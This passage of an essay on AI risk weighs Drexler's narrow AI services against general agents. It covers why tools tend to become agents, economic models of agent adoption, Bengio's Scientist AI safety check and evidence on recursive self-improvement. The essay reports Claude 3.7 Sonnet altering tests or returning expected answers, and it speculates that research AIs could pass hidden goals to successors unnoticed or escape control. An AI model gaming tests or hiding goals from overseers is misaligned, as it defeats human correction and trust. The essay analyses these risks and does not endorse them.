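Ngo gives several reasons to expect the unified agent to win. Some work is hard to divide among services. While writing about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so it may be wasteful to build those abilities into every service separately. And a system that learns new tasks as quickly as a person wouldn't need a development service to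 train a replacement for each one.

The history of machine learning partly supports these points. Researchers in computer vision and translation used to build systems from parts they had designed by hand, but they got better results with end-to-end training, in which a single network learns the whole task from examples. The useful internal divisions were ones that nobody would have thought of. Drexler cites a translation system that learned to divide its work among thousands of small networks, each specialising in peculiar features of language. But as Ngo notes, Drexler's model requires each service to do a specific, known task. Otherwise we could call each lobe of the brain a service, and the whole brain would still be as dangerous as any other general agent.

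Drexler replies that a wide range of tasks has no single "end" to train towards. Witty conversation and safe driving, for example, need different data and different measures of success. Most bodies of knowledge also have little to do with one another, so a chemist gains little from knowing how to manage customer relations. A driving system might even benefit from parts trained elsewhere, since playgrounds offer more examples of children chasing balls than roads do.

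The modular and integrated views could each be right at different times. With enough data and computing power, an integrated system may outperform a modular one at any given task, but developers will keep finding harder tasks for which they don't yet have enough of either. They would build modular systems for those tasks and later replace them with single trained systems. In an intermediate design, several services could share one language model and send their errors back to improve it, which would raise performance but make the boundaries between the services harder to inspect.

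Ngo's more practical worry is about who coordinates the services. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it, a company has little reason to keep the executive. The company might then merge its services into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Even without such a goal, a program that assigns work to all the others would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans for a long time. Drexler could split that job into bounded services too, but it is again unclear whether the divided version could compete.

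Despite these objections, Ngo finds it plausible that services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. He also thinks such services would be much less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe. But he doesn't expect services to stay ahead once developers can build unified agents.

### What developers actually built

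OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. In the following years, companies trained general models on text about all kinds of subjects, and the same model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. This contradicted one of Drexler's main expectations, that specialised systems would provide specialised services. In 2019 he had written that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because abilities it didn't need would waste resources, but a modern language model that translates well can also plan a route.

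Drexler's own argument that developers would train centrally and spread the cost over many copies helps to explain this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company wants 100 services and that training each one separately costs $10 million, for a total of $1 billion. Training one general model for $400 million and adapting it to each job for $1 million would cost only $500 million, and the savings would grow with each additional service.

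Drexler's picture of how people would use AI has held up much better. Companies sell general models as coding assistants, search tools and customer-service programs, and they adapt them to these roles with further training and instructions. In 2023, Drexler looked back at his report and concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier. In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that "agentic" workflows organise task-focused behaviour. He is judging his own theory there, and a team of agents fits it only partly, because the members may have separate jobs but can all be copies of one general model, each able to do the others' work.

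Drexler's original account relied heavily on services having built-in limits on what they could do, whatever their users wanted. Using a general model for a narrow job weakens this safeguard, because the model is limited mainly by its training to refuse, its instructions and its access to other software, and a user may be able to change some of these. Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro left most of the skill intact, which suggests that built-in limits are hard to restore.

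Drexler accepted much of this in 2023. He wrote that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a single general system would be too complex to be attractive. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. In his view, language models don't need goals to be intelligent, but with the right prompt they can act as if they had them, and may propose plans for world conquest.

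### Whether the danger needs an agent

If services can cover every task, AI could have the breadth that a catastrophe might require without being an agent. For example, an intelligence agency that set out to dominate a rival country could use a different service for each part of the operation. The services would be general only as a collection, and they would have no aim beyond each request. This counts against the claim that only a general agent can cause a catastrophe. It gives only limited support to the claim that narrow superhuman skill is enough, because the intelligence agency benefits from having a service for every step, not from one superhuman skill. In 2023, Drexler expected the dominant threat to be irresponsible, power-hungry or malicious people.

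Extinction and permanent loss of control are harder to bring about with narrow services. Services could provide the weapons, persuasion and secrecy on Vermeer's list, but someone or something would still have to keep the campaign going for years. People might manage this for a time. A loop of services could take over, but a loop that plans and acts towards one goal for years is an agent in every sense that matters here, even if none of its parts is one.

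The general-agent claim may therefore be right about the largest disasters, provided that "agent" includes systems that people assemble from parts. A law against training general agents wouldn't cover one that somebody assembled from permitted services, and inspectors who tested each service separately could easily miss it. Inspectors would also need to know which services can call which others, how long they can run, and when a person must approve the next step.

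## Why tools tend to be turned into agents

Drexler expected AI services to work so well that people would have little practical reason to build a general agent. Other writers think a world of skilled tools would be unstable, because people would keep finding tools more useful when they let them act.

A very small change can turn a tool into an agent. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a tool as software that works out which action would score best on some measure and explains its findings to a person. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. The independent researcher Gwern disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will beat tools at both acting and thinking.

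### Acting without approval

Gwern's economic argument is that an owner's incentive to remove people from a process grows as the AI improves. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that as one part of a process gets faster, the remaining parts increasingly limit the speed of the whole. Suppose an AI spends 50 minutes on a job and a person spends 10 minutes checking the result. Dropping the check would shorten the job by a sixth. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the whole job takes 15 minutes, and dropping the check would shorten it by two thirds.

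People can also limit the quality of a system's decisions. In "advanced chess", human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. According to Gwern, by about 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

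A person can also keep the power to approve a system's actions without really using it. Gwern writes that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that work pressure was leading them to approve actions without really checking them. A system overseen this way is close to an agent in practice, even if its design still requires human approval.

Chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people, because every game has a clear winner. A hospital or a foreign ministry would find it much harder to tell whether its staff were improving the AI's decisions. Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of severe failures may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

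Restraint would also have to be widespread. Suppose 50 companies could each build an agent, and each has a 95 percent chance of choosing not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 hold back is about 8 percent (0.95⁵⁰). One company's agent wouldn't transform the economy by itself, but it could take customers from the other 49.

### Choosing what to learn

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because software that chooses its own data and calculations learns more from the same resources. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic at one of 1,024 possible doses. A system that chooses each test based on the last result can halve the range every time and find the threshold in ten tests. A system that had to choose all its tests in advance would need 1,023 to be sure of finding it.

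Similar choices arise at every level of AI. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to compute. During training, software can select the most useful examples or try out different network designs. A finished system can search the internet or run experiments.

Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to answering questions. He notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. The proof also doesn't account for the harm an agent might do while it learns.

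This argument defines action so broadly that it includes a translation program choosing which words to concentrate on. Making that choice brings the program no closer to seeking power. Searching the internet and running experiments matter more for safety because they affect the world outside the program. The need for better learning therefore explains why developers let AI make choices, but not why they must give it control over anything important.

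Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them. But he thinks most of the intelligence comes from training very large models to predict a fixed body of data, which requires no agency. He estimates that 99.9 percent of the computation used to make the chat model GPT-3.5 went into training its next-word predictor. A light "adapter" then turned the predictor into a chatbot.

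Later models have weakened this argument, because reinforcement learning apparently made OpenAI's o1 much more capable than GPT-4o while hardly changing how well it predicted text. Even if Barak is right about where the intelligence comes from, his account makes tools look easier to turn into agents. If the predictor takes 99.9 percent of the computation and the adapter 0.1 percent, someone who already has the predictor might need very little more computation to turn it into an agent.

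### When the best plan is to use the AI

In *Tools want to become agents*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a tool AI might recommend that it be turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks the AI for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else they own. For almost any goal, the best plan might then be to let the AI carry it out. The plan could also do this less openly, by having the user consult the AI at every step and follow its advice, which would give the AI much the same influence.

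A tool doesn't need desires for this to happen, despite the essay's title. A chat model could sensibly advise someone who wants to monitor a website overnight to give the job to an agent. To do that, the model has to understand that an AI is one of the available resources, which Google Maps doesn't. This understanding is part of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness.

Some readers objected that a tool with a limited task would finish it and stop. Google Maps, for example, sends drivers to the destination they ask for. Armstrong replied that a tool could stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan could still be to turn the tool into an agent. But a person would have to accept the plan, so his argument shows how people might be tempted to convert a tool, not how a tool could convert itself. Another reader raised what seems the more realistic danger, asking how to prevent people from adding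 agency gradually when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

Companies are building agents deliberately because users and investors want them, but they might also produce more agency than they intend. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sometimes altered the tests for its code or returned the expected answers without solving the problem. It was already working as a coding agent, so this shows that agents can take unwanted initiative, but it doesn't show that a pure tool would become an agent.

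### An economy of tools and an economy of agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a RAND report, estimates how much economic growth a society might give up by keeping AI as a tool. The model compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them. Output Y in the two worlds is

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × [A × (L + ωN)]^(1−α),

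where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, measures how strongly output depends on capital.

AI also speeds up research, which raises A. In Tool World, it makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, each AI researcher does the work of one to 20 people, and the number of agents grows as society invests in computers and computing gets cheaper. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing uncertain values at random from wide ranges.

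| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grows 3.8 percentage points faster than Tool World's on average, with a median gap of 2.6 points. Sytsma describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. The best rounded figure is 3.6, since the detailed results give 3.55. A few extreme simulations greatly raise this average. Twenty years of growth at the two median rates would make Agent World's economy only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's.

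Agent World's faster growth follows partly from the definitions, and Sytsma calls it unsurprising. The human population limits growth in Tool World, while Agent World can keep adding workers. Agents are also at least as productive as people in every simulation, and Sytsma assumes that they are safe and that the economy adjusts to them smoothly. Tool World still grew faster in about 2 percent of simulations, in which agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

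The comparison also changes generality and agency together. Tool World has specialised systems, while Agent World has systems that can do any human job, so the gap between the two worlds doesn't measure the value of agency alone. Drexler's services fit neither world, because they could eventually do every task under human direction.

The model still suggests why people might find it hard to hold back from building agents. In the median simulation, if agents become able to multiply themselves one year sooner, the gain is worth about 60 percent of a year's economic output. Sytsma also calculates that Tool World would be the better choice if its safety and other benefits were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual output, which they easily would be if it prevented human extinction. But a company that builds agents can keep much of the profit while everyone shares the risk.

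### Which decisions people might keep

Drexler accepts that competition will give AI control over some decisions. People are too slow to guide a defensive missile or trade shares in milliseconds. But he expects people to keep control of strategy, where quality matters more than speed, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer them excellent options.

People can control strategy and still respond quickly. For example, officials have revised American nuclear strategy over decades, but it includes plans for immediate retaliation. In an emergency, a leader could quickly choose from a list of good options. Drexler also thinks senior people will want to keep their authority, and that giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

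Amdahl's law supports Drexler here. If a board spends one week choosing a strategy for the next year, handing that choice to AI would cut the total time by at most about 2 percent. The chess example is more of a problem for him, because people who choose from a machine's suggestions may eventually make the results worse.

AI can be dangerous even if it controls only tactics. An agent that breaks into networks makes tactical decisions, and automated forces that fire on each other could start a war before any leader decided to. Drexler's argument gives some reason to expect that people will keep setting the overall goals, but no reason to expect that AI will remain a tool in the strict sense.

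### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build highly capable AI that isn't an agent. He launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop this "Scientist AI". *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances (the ways a system can affect the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, and proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two.

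Models that learn to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives. Gwern took this danger more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate an agent. To reduce it, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling most text in the training data as something a person said. "I must survive" would become "someone wrote that they must survive", which the model would treat as a fact to explain rather than a goal to adopt. The model would learn to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and developers would never reward it for what happened after people used its predictions.

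A separate layer of software would check each answer or action before releasing it. It would use the predictor to estimate how much the action would raise the log-odds of a particular harm compared with doing nothing. If an action raised the probability of harm from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 2 would withhold it.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

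P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

To find R, they group possible predictors by their score on the training objective, work out what share of each group is dangerous before training begins, and take the largest share. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors for their effects.

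The proposal is far from a finished system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling process must achieve but don't provide a complete algorithm for it. Their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor. For example, an honest predictor could help a terrorist by correctly estimating which virus design would work.

Scientist AI may also supervise agents instead of replacing them. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a software update and a predictor that estimates the consequences before the system installs it. The Logic reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a safety check that companies can attach to existing models. Such a check could make agents safer, but it might also make companies more willing to use them.

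LawZero's funding has grown quickly. The organization started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help LawZero open a Berlin office and set up a computing partnership in Canada.

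### How much deployed AI works as an agent

Large companies are gradually moving towards agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), 40 percent of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. About a fifth of all respondents were scaling up coding agents.

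Other surveys give different figures, partly because their questions differ. A Genpact survey found that 79 percent of respondents had agents in production, but only 20 percent said their organisations used them broadly and consistently (EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026)). In an IBM survey of 1,667 senior executives, 48 percent said agents acted across workflows, while 75 percent reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action (EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026)). Both companies sell AI services, so they have an interest in making agents look popular.

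Few companies seem to let agents make decisions without a person. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (2026) puts the share at 10 percent. This fits Drexler's expectation that people will keep important decisions for themselves, but it may also reflect how unreliable agents still are. If unreliability is the reason, companies will remove more of the human checks as agents improve. Attackers may move faster, since criminal groups don't follow compliance rules.

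### Different futures or successive stages

The dangers from skilled tools and general agents look more like overlapping stages than separate futures. Developers have already turned language models from text predictors into advisers, and then into agents that use software. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people made only a handful of decisions in each attack.

Some tools will probably remain tools for a long time. If a protein takes months to test, a biologist gains almost nothing by letting software act without a ten-minute check. But these tools can still be dangerous, because an attacker could use one to design a virus. This risk of misuse would remain even after other AI systems had become capable agents with dangers of their own.

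Agents could also do most of the work for a long period while people set the goals. Giving a tool autonomy doesn't make it general, so a specialised hacking program that acts alone would still lack the generality in Aguirre's triple intersection. A language model already has much of that generality before anyone lets it act. The move from tool to agent could therefore be much shorter for a general chat model than for a system like AlphaFold.

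## How skill at AI research could produce general agents

An AI that was superhuman only at AI research, unlike one that was superhuman only at virology or hacking, could be used by its owner to build other systems with the skills it lacked. One narrow skill could then be enough to produce general agents, which might seek power in the way Carlsmith fears.

Drexler expected AI services to automate AI development bit by bit. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine what might happen once AI can do all of that work. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster, without needing more computing hardware.

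### The research loop

AI research proceeds in rounds. A researcher proposes an idea, such as a new way to filter training text, writes the code, runs an experiment on a small model and judges whether the result is a real improvement. If it is, the developer uses the idea to train a better model. When that model can also do research, the next round starts with a better researcher.

| Step | What AI does now | What still holds it back |
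|---|---|---|
| Propose an idea | Designs useful experiments once people have set the problem | Weaker at choosing specific new approaches |
| Write the code | Turns a written description into a working experiment | May carry out the same description in slightly different ways |
| Run the experiment | Starts it, watches it and reports the results | Computing power, which is scarce and expensive |
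| Judge the result | Interprets it and plans the next experiment | Often fails to check whether a gain is due to chance |
| Train a better model | Trains small models without help | People still decide on the largest training runs and pay for them |

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well AIs choose and interpret experiments. It has eight open-ended research tasks. In one, the AI under test has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text in all nine. The AI only describes experiments and reads the reports. A separate coding agent, the same one for every AI tested, writes and runs the code, so an AI can't score well just by being a better programmer.

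Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Each attempt could use one AI chip for up to 40 hours. They scored a model by its compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed to reach a result / chip time the model needed to reach the same result.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the leading models, which reflects how efficiently they match experts, doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since then. But the quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

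The tasks are easier than real research in some ways, because each has a quick and reliable score and nobody has to decide which problem is worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check its results, whereas the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied at random and later ignored any gain smaller than that.

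None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the scientific literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, possibly because combining known methods works best for both people and models when they have forty hours and one chip.

Another test suggests that AI is weaker at deciding what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on specific approaches. This test penalises good ideas that nobody published, so it measures resemblance to human researchers more than quality. Quality is harder to test because experts often disagree about it. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, using experienced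 researchers' preferences as the correct answers. It estimates that another human researcher would agree with those preferences only about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### When progress feeds on itself

Even if AI did every step, progress might not accelerate, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A standard model of economic growth captures both effects. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of computing power. Let E be research effort, and let g be the percentage rate at which S grows. Then

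g = k × E^λ × S^(−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

While people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies can hire. If AI does it, better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers or better ones, so E rises with S. Replacing E with S gives

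g = k × S^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI software has become about three times as efficient each year, so its efficiency has doubled roughly every eight months. The table starts from that pace and uses two invented pairs of exponents.

| Doubling of S | Months needed if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 | Months needed if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8 |
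|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Second | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| Third | 5.3 | 12.1 |
| Fourth | 4.3 | 14.9 |
| Fifth | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| All five | About 28 | About 63 |

With the exponents in the middle column, each doubling takes 19 percent less time than the one before, and S would become infinite after about 43 months. That can't happen, so something must slow the growth first. Genewein and colleagues expect growth of this kind to follow an S-shaped curve, and they say nobody knows where it would start to level off for AI research.

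Eth and Davidson conclude from evidence on past research that the feedback could outweigh the diminishing returns. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. Their result depends partly on how far today's software is from the best possible software, which is very hard to know.

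### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

A company can copy an AI researcher almost for free, but each copy needs computing power to test its ideas. If the number of chips stays the same, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

The growth equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers' labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C, so that

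E = L^0.5 × C^0.5.

If L grows with S but C is fixed, E grows only with the square root of S. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the exponent on S falls from 0.3 to 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1. Growth in S then slows instead of accelerating, with each doubling taking about 7 percent longer than the last.

Eth and Davidson take this objection seriously, along with the related problem that training a model from scratch takes months. They answer that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need. If each doubling of S halves the computing power needed for an experiment, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the exponent returns to 0.3. This answer is weaker for ideas that researchers can test only on the largest models, because companies keep making those models larger.

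Choosing better experiments is another way around the bottleneck. A researcher with a compute multiplier of 2 gets as much from one hour on a chip as an expert gets from two. Jaffe and Sherburn apply this to *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), in which Cunningham and colleagues calculate when AI progress would sustain itself. In that model, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research effort by about 17 percent for progress to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase at about 9 percent, but they leave out improvement in the choice of experiments. Since December 2025, that improvement has been worth about 16 percent more experimental computing power per point.

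Adding it makes progress self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress is self-sustaining only for the more favourable values, and for none of them if experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. The extrapolations assume that skill on a single chip improves as quickly as skill at research on thousands of chips.

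### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Data from inside two companies suggest that AI progress has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on an internal index since October 2025, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8), though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests.

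METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026. It says growth in computing power for training can't explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's later jump may therefore be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, a year late. Nobody attributed OpenAI's jump to AI agents doing research, because the agents of that time weren't good enough.

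OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows a sharper change. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss on the company's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra and Denain date the change to February 2026, after which the loss fell about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, would have taken OpenAI nearly three years at the old rate but would take less than five months at the new one. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

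This jump also has a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that one of its leaders described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. Applying that much accumulated research at once would make the loss fall quickly for a while, even if people had done all of the research.

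More data could show which of these explanations is right. After a one-time gain, progress would continue at a new but steady rate, whereas with a self-reinforcing loop it should keep accelerating. Too little time has passed since either jump to tell. Better tests would help, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

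### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply changed its predictions because of METR's study of Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their boldest August forecast had given this speedup less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

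They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. By this they mean roughly that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with a team of the best human researchers and no AI. Most of their methods put this between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will also outperform top human experts at virtually everything else before 2028.

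The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them extend recent trends at Anthropic. If nostalgebraist is right about those trends, the dates would all move later. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the overall conclusion.

### Whether self-improvement is only assumed

Newport considers recursive self-improvement a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. He calls it a "rhetorical crutch" because it lets companies predict superintelligence without saying how to build it. He thinks larger language models won't supply the missing inventions, and that saying the models will work out the rest explains nothing.

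Much of this criticism is fair. Nobody can observe λ and β directly, and estimates from human research may not apply once AI does the work. A speed-up of 1.7 times is compatible with λ being less than β, in which case AI would give research a large boost and progress would then gradually slow.

But the argument doesn't require anyone to know the design of a superintelligence in advance. Genewein and colleagues attribute past gains in efficiency mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. TasteVal measures skill at this kind of work, and the best model already does it more efficiently than experts. AI has also produced new ideas in other fields. In 2026, for example, it proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. The proof is only partial evidence that AI could find the inventions Newport has in mind, because mathematicians can check a proof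 much faster than AI researchers can test a new way to train a large model.

Newport's objection was stronger when self-improvement was only a thought experiment. Researchers have now measured parts of the loop and can check each year whether it is speeding up, though they haven't shown that it can sustain itself.

### Whether research skill can stay narrow

Some parts of AI research need only narrow software, such as a program that searches for better network designs. The whole job seems to need much broader abilities. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. To choose data for a general model, a researcher has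 to decide which medical, legal and historical texts the model should learn from.

An AI could make some of those decisions by trial and error, without understanding the texts. But an AI that understood them could rule out bad choices before using any chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index tended to choose experiments better. They tested only general language models, so their results don't rule out that a specialised system could do equally well.

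The first superhuman AI researcher will therefore probably be a general system that is much better at some tasks than others. This weakens the narrow-skill claim only slightly, because an AI that understood virology well enough to select good textbooks, but was itself a mediocre virologist, could still train a system far better than any human at designing viruses.

### Whether the new systems would be general

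AI research suits AI unusually well because many experiments finish within hours and produce a clear score. A system that became superhuman at AI research through that kind of feedback might produce models that excel at programming and mathematics but improve slowly at tasks whose results take months to appear.

AI progress sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures when reasoning models appeared, but not on the fourth, which allows only five attempts at a task and no outside tools. One explanation is that companies hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. If so, progress might be fast only where developers can build good practice tasks, and an AI researcher can't easily build one for running a war or controlling an epidemic. In Luuk's simulation, too, slow tests held back even an agent that always chose perfectly.

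However, people face the same slow feedback. A general may fight only one or two wars, and a diplomat may negotiate only a few major treaties. To outperform them, an AI needs to learn more than they do from limited experience, which is one goal of AI research. Success would carry over to many fields, but experiments would still be necessary, since better learning can't reveal how a new virus spreads if the existing data don't contain the answer.

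The abilities an AI needs to seize control permanently, such as military strategy and running an economy without people, are mostly in these slower fields, but hacking and much of the software side of biological design are not. An intelligence explosion could therefore make misuse much more dangerous some time before it produced an agent that could take over the world.

### Whether people would still have to choose

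A company that owned a superhuman AI researcher could have it build only better tools, such as a more accurate protein model or a predictor like Bengio's Scientist AI. The company would not have to ask for a system with goals of its own to make use of the researcher's skill.

A company that wanted faster research would want a better version of the AI system that does the research, and that system is already an agent. In TasteVal, models worked towards one goal for up to five days, using the results of each experiment to plan the next. A successor that could manage a research programme for a year would be a much stronger agent, even if the company thought of it only as a better research tool.

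People might also no longer understand what they were choosing. If the time between model generations fell from eight months to three and a half, staff would have less than half as long to test each model. AI would also have written more of the code and perhaps the tests. A research system with its own goals could then pass them on to its successor without anyone noticing. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are still unsure how to align AI. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

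One company's restraint might not last. Lifland and colleagues also expect that China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself. A limit on pretraining would leave another gap, because companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A company with a superhuman AI researcher could make a great deal of progress on this before the limit was lifted.
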